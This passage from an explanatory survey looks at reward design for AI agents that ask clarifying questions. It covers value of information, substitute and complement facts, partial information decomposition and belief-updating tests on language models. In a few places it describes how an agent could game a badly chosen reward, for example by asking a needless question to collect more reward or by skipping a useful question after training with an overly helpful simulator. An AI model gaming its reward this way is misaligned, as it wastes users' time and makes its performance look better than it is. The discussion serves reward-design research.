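The solver values facts one at a time. It computes each fact's regret twice, once for an agent that knows only the records and once for an agent that also knows all the other hidden facts. The return time of vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 in the first case and 0.007 in the second. A 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride has a regret of 0 in the first case and 0.141 in the second. The two figures show that a fact's value depends on other facts, but they don't show which ones, and the solver doesn't compute values for pairs or larger groups.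 It also doesn't check whether a look-alike matters to an agent that knows only some of the other facts, though it could.

Tang and colleagues tested four models as the agent. The table's percentages of facts include everything the operator revealed before the first plan.

| Agent | Questions per task | Relevant facts uncovered | Look-alikes uncovered | Unworkable first plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
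| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the agents received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so they could usually solve the problem once they knew what it was. But their questions hardly favoured the relevant facts over the look-alikes, and on 17 of the larger tasks they didn't favour them at all. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the look-alikes. The low rates are probably due in part to the ban on general questions such as "has anything changed today?", which a colleague at work would often answer.

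Having a plan rejected helped the agents make a better one. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its average loss fell from 0.98 for the first plan to 0.62 for the last. Basing the reward on the last plan would therefore partly credit an agent for being corrected, so the researchers judge an agent's questions by its first plan.

How much a correction helps depends on who gives it. For 22 of the tasks, 19 participants played the operator in 79 sessions, using notes that listed the hidden facts. The researchers compared the participants' replies with those of a language model given the same notes and a single prompt. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the model's. In those replies, participants often said only that the plan was wrong. Their replies were also shorter, averaging 24 characters against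 the model's 35.

The same agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced unworkable first plans in 32.9% of sessions with people and 48.5% of sessions with the simulator. The last plans were unworkable in 7.6% of sessions with people and 6.1% with the simulator. The researchers then adjusted a second simulator to match the human replies. This simulator withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time and played the operator in the tests of the four models.

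These replies are also relevant to the strategy of acting first and waiting for a correction. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiment, that strategy saved questions because the simulated user corrected wrong answers. With people who often reject a plan without correcting it, a question asked beforehand would be worth more. An agent trained with an overly helpful simulator could learn to skip that question.

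### When nobody knows the payoffs

Bits have a large practical advantage because they don't require payoffs. Dong and colleagues assigned the payoffs for their guessing games, and Tang and colleagues had a solver with access to the true problem. A training set of ordinary requests may include the right answers, but it rarely includes how bad each possible mistake would be.

A wrong guess about a payoff can stop an agent from asking a useful question. If the nursery's agent put the loss of a tropical plant at 100 instead of 1,000, it would value the answer at 0.8 instead of 9.8. It would then not ask, because the question takes up customer time valued at 2.

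The two measures are identical when the agent's only decision is to report its probabilities and its payoff is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Its best report is its actual belief, and its expected payoff is −H, the negative of the entropy, so the value of a question is its expected information gain. Bits are therefore a sensible reward when the agent only has to identify the target and no wrong answer is worse than another. The missing year in the financial table is close to this case.

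An interviewer may not have a decision in mind. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea. Either answer can provide one bit of information, but only the first is very useful to the recruiter. The value of information can capture this difference if the decision is whether to hire the candidate. It is harder to apply when the recruiter unexpectedly learns that the candidate worked at NASA and wants to hear more, or when a historian records someone's memories for readers with their own purposes.

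One alternative is to let a language model judge what is worth pursuing, but models disagree about this. In one study, 11 models judged whether each of the same 142 arguments was worth pursuing for each of 71 objectives. The correlations between pairs of models were mostly between 0.20 and 0.60. In simulated interviews of 100 questions, the average number of topics covered ranged from 23 to 45, depending only on the model. Several models marked down repeated points only when the prompt told them that repetition was less valuable. A reward based on such judgements would therefore depend heavily on the judge and its instructions, at least for models of this size (3 to 72 billion parameters).

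Another alternative is to count new facts. In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) collected 2,281 human-to-human conversations from oral histories, court hearings, journalism and academic interviews. They trained models on these conversations with a reward for each name, place or other named item that the respondent was the first to mention.

This count is easy to compute, but it measures neither bits nor value. An interviewer earns ten points when a respondent lists ten former colleagues, but may earn none when a respondent explains a change of mind. One reply in the oral histories earned 223 points because it was a very long story, while the average in the academic interviews was 0.3. The researchers call the reward minimal. The models trained with it wrote questions that were about as close to human interviewers' questions as those from models trained only to imitate the conversations. No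 one answered the models' questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward makes interviews more productive.

When the purpose is to get to know a person, the target can be something about that person, such as a student's knowledge or a user's preferences in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025). Such traits are hard to describe directly with probabilities, so the paper defines uncertainty through the model's predictions.

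The writer Gwern proposes a related method in *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*. A model first learns from a large set of personality tests, with each answer labeled by the person who gave it. For each person, a program then finds the question whose answer most raises the log probability the model gives to the correct label. It repeats this with the remaining questions until the model can identify the person. The model then trains on the resulting interviews.

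The reward for each question is thus the realised gain, in bits, of information about who the person is. Gwern argues for this reward on the grounds that a model that has learned which of all possible personalities someone has can use that knowledge for any later task, from recommending pictures to imitating the person's writing. So nobody has to specify in advance which decision the information will serve.

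No experiments have tested the proposal yet. Another problem is that an answer can identify a person without helping the model understand them much. The name of the street where someone grew up, for example, may single them out but reveal little about their tastes. The first stage mostly avoids this problem by using only questions from personality tests, but in a later stage the model may ask anything.

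## Facts that matter only together and facts that repeat each other

In Tang and colleagues' Ask2Decide tasks, one vehicle's return time mattered much less to an agent that already knew the other hidden facts, while the limit on each passenger's ride mattered much more. Economists call facts substitutes if knowing one makes the other less valuable, and complements if knowing one makes the other more valuable.

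Let v(A) be what the agent gains by learning fact A alone, and v(A, B) what it gains by learning both A and B. The gain can be measured in bits or in the payoff of a decision. To an agent that already knows A, fact B is worth v(A, B) − v(A). The facts are substitutes if this is less than v(B) and complements if it is more. If they are equal, the values of the two facts add up.

Rearranging this test makes it symmetric in A and B. The facts are substitutes if v(A) + v(B) > v(A, B) and complements if v(A) + v(B) < v(A, B). If learning A lowers the value of B, then learning B lowers the value of A by the same amount.

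### Three simple cases

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight, and the target is whether they landed on different sides. Computer scientists call this the exclusive-or of the two results. If the agent learns that the first coin landed heads, the chance that the coins differ is still one half, so the agent has gained no information about the target. Once it also learns the second result, it knows whether the coins differ.

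| The two facts | First alone (bits) | Second alone (bits) | Both (bits) | Second, if the agent knows the first (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, when the target is whether they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same fair bit, told twice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The day and the place of a meeting, each with two equally likely values, when the target is both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The coded message and its key are like the two coins, which are informative only together. An agent that considers only what it will learn from the next reply therefore has no reason to ask about either coin. The delivery date that both the customer and the warehouse report is like the bit told twice.

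### Two opinions about a fault

Most pairs of facts fall between these extremes. Suppose a machine has broken down, and the fault is equally likely to be in the pump or the valve. Two mechanics have inspected it separately. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

One opinion moves the agent's belief from 50/50 to 80/20. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72, a gain of 0.28 bits. With two opinions there are two possibilities:

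- The mechanics agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The agent is then 94% sure (0.64 / 0.68), and 0.32 bits of entropy remain.
- They disagree with probability 0.32. The agent is back at 50/50, with 1 bit of entropy.

The average entropy after both opinions is 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.54 bits, so together they provide 0.46 bits of information. The second opinion adds only 0.18 bits to the first, compared with the 0.28 it would provide alone. The opinions are therefore substitutes, even though neither mechanic copied the other.

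The second opinion gives less information because the agent can partly predict it from the first. An answer's gain is its entropy minus the entropy it would still have for someone who knew the target. For someone who knew where the fault was, the first opinion would not help predict the second, so the amount subtracted stays at 0.72 bits. But an agent that has heard one mechanic say "pump" expects the other to say the same with probability 0.68, which lowers the entropy of the second opinion from 1 bit to 0.90. The gain is therefore 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 bits.

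The same argument works for any two clues that are independent given the target, which means that someone who knew the target could not use one clue to predict the other. The general formula is:

v(A) + v(B) − v(A, B) = I(A; B) − I(A; B | T)

Here v is in bits. The first term on the right is how much the two facts reveal about each other, and the last term is how much they would reveal about each other to someone who knew the target. If the facts are independent given the target, the last term is zero. The first term can't be negative, so the facts are then never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, prove this for any number of such facts.

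When facts are independent of each other before the agent knows the target, the first term on the right of the formula is zero, so together they give at least as many bits as the sum of what each gives alone. For example, suppose a shop can deliver today if at least one of its two vans is free, and each van is free with probability one half, independently of the other. The chance of a delivery is 75%, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Asking about one van gives 0.31 bits on average and asking about both gives all 0.81, so the second answer adds an average of 0.50.

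This is an average over two situations. The second answer is worth nothing if the first van is free, because the shop can deliver anyway, and a full bit if the first van is busy. Chen and Waggoner therefore also define a stricter "pointwise" kind of substitutes, for which the value of one answer must not rise after any possible answer to the other question.

### The verdict can change with the decision

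Measured in bits, the two mechanics' opinions are always substitutes. But suppose the agent has to order one spare part, and only the chance of ordering the right one matters.

If the fault is equally likely to be in the pump or the valve, one mechanic's opinion raises the agent's chance of ordering the right part from 50% to 80%. A second opinion doesn't raise it further. If the mechanics agree, the agent orders the same part it would have ordered anyway. If they disagree, the two parts are equally likely to be the right one, so the agent may as well follow the first mechanic.

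Now suppose that nine in ten such faults are in the pump. If one mechanic says "valve", the pump is still the better guess:

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

Neither opinion alone can change which part the agent orders, so each is worth 0 on its own. If both mechanics say "valve", the chance that the fault is in the pump falls to 0.36, and the agent should order the valve. This happens one time in ten, and switching to the valve then raises the chance of being right from 0.36 to 0.64. Together the opinions are worth 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028, which raises the overall chance of ordering the right part from 0.900 to 0.928.

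| Starting chance that it is the pump | Measure | One opinion | Both opinions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Bits | 0.278 | 0.461 | Substitutes |
| 50% | Chance of the right part | 0.300 | 0.300 | Substitutes |
| 90% | Bits | 0.105 | 0.190 | Substitutes |
| 90% | Chance of the right part | 0 | 0.028 | Complements |
| 90% | Quadratic score | 0.030 | 0.068 | Complements |

The last row uses squared error, a common way to score forecasts. Chen and Waggoner used it in their own example with a 90% starting chance and 80% accurate clues. This score gives some credit for every improvement in a forecast, so the reversal doesn't depend on the all-or-nothing choice between two parts.

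The shape of the payoff explains the reversal. Chen and Waggoner plot the best payoff the agent can expect against its belief. For the choice of a part, the graph is a V with its corner at 50%, where the agent switches from one part to the other. Information has value only if it can move the belief past the corner. Starting from 90%, one opinion moves the belief to 69% or 97%, both on the same arm of the V, so it has no value alone. Two opinions can move it to 36%, on the other arm. When the payoff is measured in bits, the graph curves everywhere, so any information that can change the belief has value.

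The reversal can also go the other way, with answers that are complements in bits but substitutes for a decision. Suppose the shop earns 25 if it promises a delivery today and keeps the promise, and loses 75 if it breaks the promise. With a 75% chance of a free van, the promise is worth 0 on average (0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75). If the agent asks about one van, it hears "free" half the time and makes the promise, which earns 25. If it hears "busy", a promise would lose money on average, so it makes none. Asking about one van is therefore worth 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. Asking about both is worth 0.75 × 25 = 18.75, so the second answer adds only 6.25, half as much as the first.

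### Facts that keep the same verdict in every decision

In *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010) call two facts substitutes only if v(A) + v(B) is at least v(A, B) in every possible decision problem, and complements only if the sum is at most v(A, B) in every one.

Their first example of complements is an enemy's encrypted messages and the code that deciphers them. Each is worth nothing alone for any decision, so the two can't be worth less together than separately. Their example of substitutes is two advisers who work from the same sources and give exactly the same advice.

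Nobody can check every decision problem one by one, so Börgers and colleagues compare two lotteries instead. In the first, a coin toss decides which of the two facts the agent learns. In the second, it decides whether the agent learns both facts or neither. The first lottery is worth half of v(A) + v(B), and the second is worth half of v(A, B). The facts are substitutes if the first lottery is at least as good in every decision, and complements if the second is. The statistician David Blackwell had already worked out how to tell whether one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision, so his methods can determine whether either condition holds.

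In the simplest setting, the target and each fact have two possible values, and each fact is informative by itself. Two facts can then be complements only if they show what Börgers and colleagues call "meaning reversal". This happens when two answers each make the same value of the target more likely if heard alone, but together leave it no more likely than it was at the start.

In an example from Dow and Gorton (1993), two analysts study a technology company. One learns whether the lead engineer will leave to found a competitor. The other learns whether the engineer's technology is likely to work. It is good news if the technology will work and the engineer stays. It is also good if the technology will fail and the engineer leaves, because the company then keeps its dominant position. The other two combinations are bad news, so neither analyst can tell whether their own finding is good or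 bad without knowing the other's.

Under the definition used here, two facts are substitutes only if the strongest single answer in each direction leaves the other fact with nothing to add. The mechanics' opinions aren't substitutes, because a second "pump" always makes the agent surer. They aren't complements either, because they show no meaning reversal. Two mechanics both saying "valve" never makes the valve less likely. Both results fit the table above.

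Substitutes of this kind are rare because almost any small change in the probabilities stops the facts from being substitutes. Some complements survive such changes, but not all do. Börgers and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast and information about how good the forecaster is. Knowing about the forecaster is worthless without the forecast, so the two are complements. But if the information about the forecaster also hints slightly at tomorrow's weather, the hint alone has some value to someone who is almost undecided about what to do. If the forecast is strong enough to settle the choice, the hint has no value once that person has heard the forecast, so the two facts are no longer complements in every decision.

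### A definition for one decision at a time

Chen and Waggoner object that a definition that must hold for every decision leaves most pairs of facts unclassified. They give the example of temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air condenses). Rain is likely when the two are close, so they are complements for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. For someone deciding how warmly to dress, they may be substitutes, because either one gives a fair idea of how the day will feel.

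Their definition therefore applies to one decision problem and one set of starting probabilities. It also covers groups of more than two facts. Let S be some of the facts in the group and L a larger set that includes all of S. The group consists of substitutes if, for every such pair of sets and every further fact B:

v(S and B) − v(S) ≥ v(L and B) − v(L)

In words, a fact never becomes more valuable as the agent learns more of the others. For complements the inequality is reversed.

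A group of facts can be neither substitutes nor complements. Suppose an agent can get the coded message, a copy of it, and the key. The key is worth nothing at first but one bit once the agent has the message, so the facts aren't substitutes. The copy is worth one bit to an agent that has only the key, but nothing to an agent that also has the original message, so the facts aren't complements either.

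A single source can also combine both effects. Suppose two colleagues both know the day of a meeting, while one has a coded message giving the place and the other has the key. There are two possible days and two possible places, all equally likely. If the agent asks either colleague for everything they know, it learns the day and gains 1 bit. Asking the other as well reveals the place and adds a second bit. The colleagues' separate values therefore add up exactly to their joint value, as they would if their knowledge were unrelated.

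A small change in the payoffs can turn substitutes into complements. Chen and Waggoner use an example with the same structure, in which the agent earns points for each part of the target that it guesses correctly. The two colleagues are substitutes if the day is worth slightly more than the place, and complements if the place is worth slightly more.

They therefore call the definition above "weak" and add two stricter versions. In the "moderate" version, the inequality must also hold when the agent has learned only part of a fact, such as whether a barometer reads above 30. In the "strong" version, it must hold even when the agent has learned a noisy report of the fact. The two colleagues are neither substitutes nor complements in these stricter senses, whatever the payoffs.

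The difference matters for an agent that asks narrow questions. Asking both colleagues for the day wastes a question, and asking one for the message is useless unless the agent also asks the other for the key. Neither problem shows up in the value of each colleague's full knowledge.

Chen and Waggoner also looked for facts that are substitutes in every decision problem, or complements in every one. They proved that the only facts that are always substitutes in the moderate sense are those that completely repeat each other's information about the target. Complements are less restricted. For example, two independent bits are complements in every decision problem if the target is their exclusive-or and each bit is 1 with a probability between 25% and 75%.

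### One number for the balance

When v is measured in bits, the difference v(A) + v(B) − v(A, B) is called interaction information or co-information. According to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016), these terms go back to McGill (1954) and Bell (2003). Some researchers reverse the sign. With the sign used here, the difference is positive when overlap is larger than joint information and negative when it is smaller.

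| The two facts | Sum of separate gains (bits) | Gain from both (bits) | Interaction information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same bit, told twice | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two mechanics, with even starting chances | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| The day from one person, the place from another | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two colleagues who share the day and split the code | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two vans | 0.62 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Two coins, when the target is whether they differ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

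Interaction information is zero in both cases, but for different reasons. When one person knows the day and another knows the place, their facts are unrelated. The two colleagues have one bit of overlap and one bit of joint information, which cancel out in the sum. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, criticise interaction information because it can't distinguish these situations.

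Griffith and Koch (2012) make the same point in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, using an example with the same structure as the two colleagues. Whatever the day and place are, the agent can get the day from either colleague but the place only from both. Griffith and Koch stress that the zero therefore does not come from averaging over different values of the target.

With more than two facts, repetition can hide joint information completely. Griffith and Koch show this with a case that has the same probabilities as the two vans. If the agent also gets a second report about the first van, the separate gains add up to 0.93 bits (3 × 0.31) instead of 0.62, while the gain from everything together is still 0.81. The sum is now more than the total, which suggests overlap, even though the agent still needs to know about both vans.

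### Splitting information into parts

A single number can't show two opposite effects, so Williams and Beer proposed measuring them separately in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). Their method, partial information decomposition, divides what two facts reveal about the target into four parts. Shared information is available from either fact. Each fact may also have unique information, which the other lacks. Joint information is available only from the two together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the equations that connect these parts with ordinary information gain:

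I(T; A) = shared + unique to A

I(T; B) = shared + unique to B

I(T; A, B) = shared + unique to A + unique to B + joint

For the two colleagues, the natural solution is 1 bit shared (the day), 1 bit joint (the place) and nothing unique. Interaction information is always the shared part minus the joint part, so it is 0 here.

There are three equations for four unknowns, so anyone who wants to calculate the parts has to define one of them separately, usually the shared part. Williams and Beer calculate how much each fact reveals about each possible value of the target, keep the smaller amount for each value, and define the shared information as the average of these amounts.

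This definition fails when one person knows the day and another knows the place. Each person provides 1 bit about every combination of day and place, so the smaller amount is always 1 bit. The definition therefore gives 1 bit of shared information and 1 bit of joint information, although the two people know entirely different things. Griffith and Koch call this result "palpably strange". Harder and colleagues explain that the definition compares only how much information each fact provides, not what it tells us. They propose an extra rule that if the target is just the two facts side by side, the shared information must equal the information the facts provide about each other, which is zero here.

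Griffith and Koch start from the joint part instead. They keep each fact's relationship with the target fixed and vary the relationship between the two facts until the facts together give the least information about the target. They count that minimum as available from the facts separately, and the rest of the original information as joint. They had no formula for the minimum, so for the case that matches the two vans they could only place the joint part between 0.27 and 0.50 bits.

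Even the designers of these measures have changed their minds about simple cases. An earlier version of Griffith and Koch's *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) argued that two independent facts can't share information about a target, which would make the shared part for the vans zero. The later version calls this claim a mistake. Both views are defensible, since the state of one van reveals nothing about the other, but "van 1 is free" and "van 2 is free" lead to the same conclusion, that the shop can deliver today.

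The disagreement continues. In *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) compare several measures on the same case. One measure puts the shared information at 0 bits, another at 0.08 bits, and three at 0.31 bits. They consider both extremes defensible, because the information gained from each fact alone and from both together doesn't show whether the two facts provide the same content.

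Some limits hold for all of these measures. If none of the four parts may be negative, the shared part can't be larger than the smaller of the two separate gains, or smaller than the interaction information. For the two mechanics, this puts the shared part between 0.10 and 0.28 bits. A positive interaction information therefore proves that there is some overlap, and a negative one proves that there is some joint information.

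Three or more facts bring a deeper problem, because the parts can add up to more than the total. Suppose the first two facts are the results of two fair coin flips and the third is whether they differ. Let the target be all three facts together. Any two of them determine the third, so the target has only 2 bits of entropy. But each fact is available both directly and by combining the other two, so each counts as a separate part of 1 bit, and the parts add up to 3 bits. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses this example to show that no measure can satisfy a standard set of rules for three facts and still have its parts add up to the total. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues had already found, in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), that their own measure for two facts could not be extended to more without producing negative parts.

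*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) compares inconsistency results with Arrow's theorem, which proves that no ranked voting system can meet a certain set of reasonable conditions. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition since 2010 and find no general agreement on which is best.

A reward for the total value of a set of facts avoids the dispute, because that value is exact once the designer has fixed the probabilities and payoffs. A bonus for joint information still depends on which measure the designer chooses. In the case of the two vans, the agent could earn anywhere from 0.19 to 0.50 bits for the same two answers.

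## Facts that cancel one another

The two mechanics disagree in about a third of breakdowns. Suppose the first says "pump", which moves the agent's belief in the pump from 50% to 80%, and the second says "valve", which moves it back to 50%. A single opinion provides 0.28 bits on average, but the reward for each of these two answers depends on how the trainer measures realised gain.

### One disagreement, three measures

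Entropy reduction is already familiar from the game with eight objects. Log-probability gain is the rise in the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the true value of the target, so only someone who knows the truth can calculate it. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or divergence for short, measures how far the new belief is from the old one:

D = Σ new(t) × log₂(new(t) / old(t))

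If the pump really is at fault, the three measures give these results in bits:

| Answer | Belief in the pump | Entropy reduction | Log-probability gain | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pump" | 50% to 80% | +0.28 | +0.68 | +0.28 |
| "Valve" | 80% to 50% | −0.28 | −0.68 | +0.32 |
| Total | 50% to 50% | 0 | 0 | +0.60 |

If the valve is at fault, the log-probability gain is −1.32 and then +1.32, which also adds up to zero.

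Entropy reduction and log-probability gain are each the difference between a score for the old belief and a score for the new one. Over a conversation, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last beliefs. Divergence is positive for every change in belief, so the agent receives 0.60 bits even though the belief ends where it began.

Neuroscientists face the same choice when they measure how much a single nerve cell response reveals about a stimulus. DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, compared entropy reduction, which they called specific information, with divergence, which they called specific surprise. Of the two, only entropy reduction adds up over a series of observations, but it can be negative, whereas divergence cannot.

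Frankel and Kamenica (2019) note in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that no useful measure can give zero for an unchanged belief, give the same total in any order, and never be negative. Suppose the agent hears "pump" and then learns that the mechanic inspected the wrong machine. Its belief goes from 50% to 80% and back. If it learns about the wrong machine first, its belief stays at 50% throughout, so the total is zero. The total must then also be zero when the belief goes to 80% and back, and since neither step can be negative, both must be zero. The same argument works for any other change of belief.

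Frankel and Kamenica therefore require only that the order make no difference on average. They prove that a measure meets all the conditions exactly when it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Divergence qualifies, but the distance between the old and new probabilities does not. An agent that starts at 50% and learns for certain where the fault is moves its belief by 0.5. If it asks a mechanic first, its belief moves by 0.3 after the mechanic's answer and by another 0.32 on average when it learns the truth, for a total of 0.62. An agent rewarded by distance would get more reward by asking a needless question before the decisive one. With divergence, the total reward averages 1 bit whether or not the agent asks the mechanic first.

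The three measures in the table also agree on average. With both opinions, starting from 50%, the totals are:

| What the mechanics say | Probability | Entropy reduction | Log-probability gain | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 64% | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Both are wrong | 4% | 0.68 | −3.09 | 0.39 |
| They disagree | 32% | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

An agent rewarded by divergence earns more when the mechanics contradict each other than when they agree, while one rewarded by entropy reduction earns the same whether both mechanics are right or both are wrong.

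Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, ask for a measure that is both additive and never negative, because negative amounts can cancel and hide what each stimulus contributes. Their measure can have both properties because it averages over all the responses that one stimulus may cause. Log-probability gain also has both properties when averaged over the possible replies. If the pump is at fault, one opinion brings 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits on average, though the reward for a single reply can still be negative.

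The averages for entropy reduction and divergence match only if the agent updates by Bayes' rule and its starting probabilities are right. Such an agent, starting with 1 bit of uncertainty, can't earn more than 1 bit of divergence on average, however often its belief changes direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2018) used this to test rationality. If beliefs move more on average than uncertainty falls, they did not come from correct Bayesian updating. A language model's probabilities may go back and forth without good reason, and a reward for any change would reward each swing.

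### When an answer leaves the agent less sure

Now suppose that nine in ten faults are in the pump, and one mechanic says "valve". The probability of a pump fault falls from 90% to 69%, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.89 bits. If the fault is in the valve, the answer has partly corrected a confident mistake, because the probability of a valve fault has risen from 10% to 31%.

Lindley noticed that a surprising result can leave an experimenter less sure than before, as Gureckis recounts in *A Note About Negative Information*. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* describes the same effect in nerve cells. When a rare stimulus appears, the first weak evidence of it makes the belief more correct but also raises its entropy.

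A misleading fact moves the belief away from the truth. It can make the agent either more or less certain:

| Effect of hearing "valve" | Belief in the pump | Actual fault | Entropy reduction | Log-probability gain | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a mistake | 90% to 69% | Valve | −0.42 | +1.62 | 0.24 |
| Misleads and adds doubt | 90% to 69% | Pump | −0.42 | −0.38 | 0.24 |
| Misleads and adds confidence | 50% to 20% | Pump | +0.28 | −1.32 | 0.28 |

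Entropy reduction penalises the correction and rewards the most misleading answer. Of the three measures, only log-probability gain distinguishes a correction from a misleading answer, because only it uses the truth. A negative gain can still come from bad luck rather than a bad question.

In *Information and Inaccuracy*, Roche and Shogenji object to treating information as a reduction in uncertainty, because people usually assume that more information leaves them better informed. They propose treating it as a reduction in expected inaccuracy instead. Log-probability gain fits that proposal, since the logarithm of the probability given to the truth is a standard score for accuracy.

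The entropy reduction an agent expects before the answer arrives can't be negative. But Gureckis points out that this expectation uses the agent's own probabilities, and if those are wrong, the actual average can be negative. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the fault is in the pump, but works at a plant where 90% of faults are in the valve. Asking one mechanic then raises its entropy by 0.24 bits on average, while the log-probability gain averages +0.83 bits. A reward for entropy reduction would teach this agent not to ask, even though the answers would make its belief much more accurate on average.

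### Ten parcels more and ten parcels fewer

Cancelling facts can also harm a decision, as the bakery's two orders did. A planner expects 40 parcels and books four vans that carry ten each. Booking one van too many wastes 5, while booking one too few means paying 5 for a courier. Today one customer adds ten parcels and another drops ten, so four vans is still the right number.

If the planner learns only about the added parcels, it books five vans and loses 5. If it learns only about the dropped parcels, it books three and also loses 5. Compared with knowing neither fact, the realised values are:

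v(neither) = 0

v(added) = −5

v(dropped) = −5

v(both) = 0

Once the planner knows one fact, the other is worth 5, so it is hard to decide how much credit to give each question. Both facts are true, and a planner that knows only one of them is sensible to act on it.

### Good's theorem

The parcels seem to contradict a well-known theorem. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative expected value for a coherent agent. Torsell writes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) that Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931.

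The theorem is about the average over all possible answers, and the loss of 5 is only one outcome. Suppose the first customer adds ten parcels with probability 20%, the second drops ten with probability 20%, and the two decisions are independent. The planner's losses are:

| First customer | Second customer | Probability | Asks neither | Asks only the first | Asks both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
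| Adds ten | No change | 16% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds ten | Drops ten | 4% | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| No change | Drops ten | 16% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| No change | No change | 64% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average loss | | | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |

Asking only the first customer raises the payoff by 5 in 16% of cases and lowers it by 5 in 4%, so the answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Asking both is worth 1.6, which is more than 0.6 + 0.6, so the answers are complements.

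Schwarz gives a short proof of the general result. An agent that decides without asking has to choose a single plan to cover every possible answer, so it gets the maximum of an average. If it asks first, it can choose the best plan for each answer and gets the average of the maxima, which can't be lower because the agent can always ignore the answer.

Whether a particular answer did harm depends on whose knowledge the calculation uses. A planner who has heard "ten more" thinks there is an 80% chance of 50 parcels. Given that belief, four vans would lose 4 on average and five would lose 1, so the answer is worth 3. Frankel and Kamenica define the value of a piece of news this way, and it is never negative. Someone who also knows about the dropped parcels would put the value at −5. A training program with access to all the hidden facts could therefore penalise a sensible question.

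Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns against another shortcut, comparing the expected payoff before and after the answer. When the plant nursery's agent learns that an order includes a tropical plant, its expected loss rises from 10 to 20 because it now needs the heated van. But without the answer, it would have used an ordinary van and lost a plant worth 1,000.

### Premises that a language model may break

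Good's theorem assumes that information is free and that asking doesn't change the payoff of any available decision. Asking a user a question takes time and may annoy them or change what they want. The theorem also assumes that the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and then chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff. The weaker models in the Battleship experiment often failed at this last step.

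A mistake in updating can make free information harmful. Suppose nine in ten faults are in the pump. An agent that asks no one orders the pump and is right 90% of the time. If one mechanic says "valve", the agent still orders the pump. But if a receptionist repeats the mechanic's opinion and the agent treats it as a second, independent one, its belief in the pump falls to 36% and it orders the valve. The agent now always orders the part the mechanic names, so it is right only as often as the mechanic is, which is 80% of the time.

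He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested how language models update. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't predict which way their own belief will move next, because they would already have taken a predictable change into account. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. The researchers measured departures from it with a regression:

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

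For a Bayesian, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means that a model's belief tends to move further towards what it already favoured, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. They gave models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and academic papers whose acceptance the models had to predict. A judge model read each model's reasoning and rated its belief at the start and the end on a scale from 0 to 1.

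Entrenchment was widespread across models, subjects and prompts. Where the right answer was known, entrenchment was associated with less accurate predictions. The ratings reflect what the models wrote, so part of the effect could come from cautious wording at the start and firmer wording at the end.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites experiments by Falck and colleagues in which the predictions of three older models, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, drifted systematically, especially over long sequences. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both the martingale test and Augenblick and Rabin's comparison to newer agents. It also corrects for noise in the measured beliefs, because that noise can make an agent appear to overreact.

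### ClarifyDelphi: questions whose answers point in opposite directions

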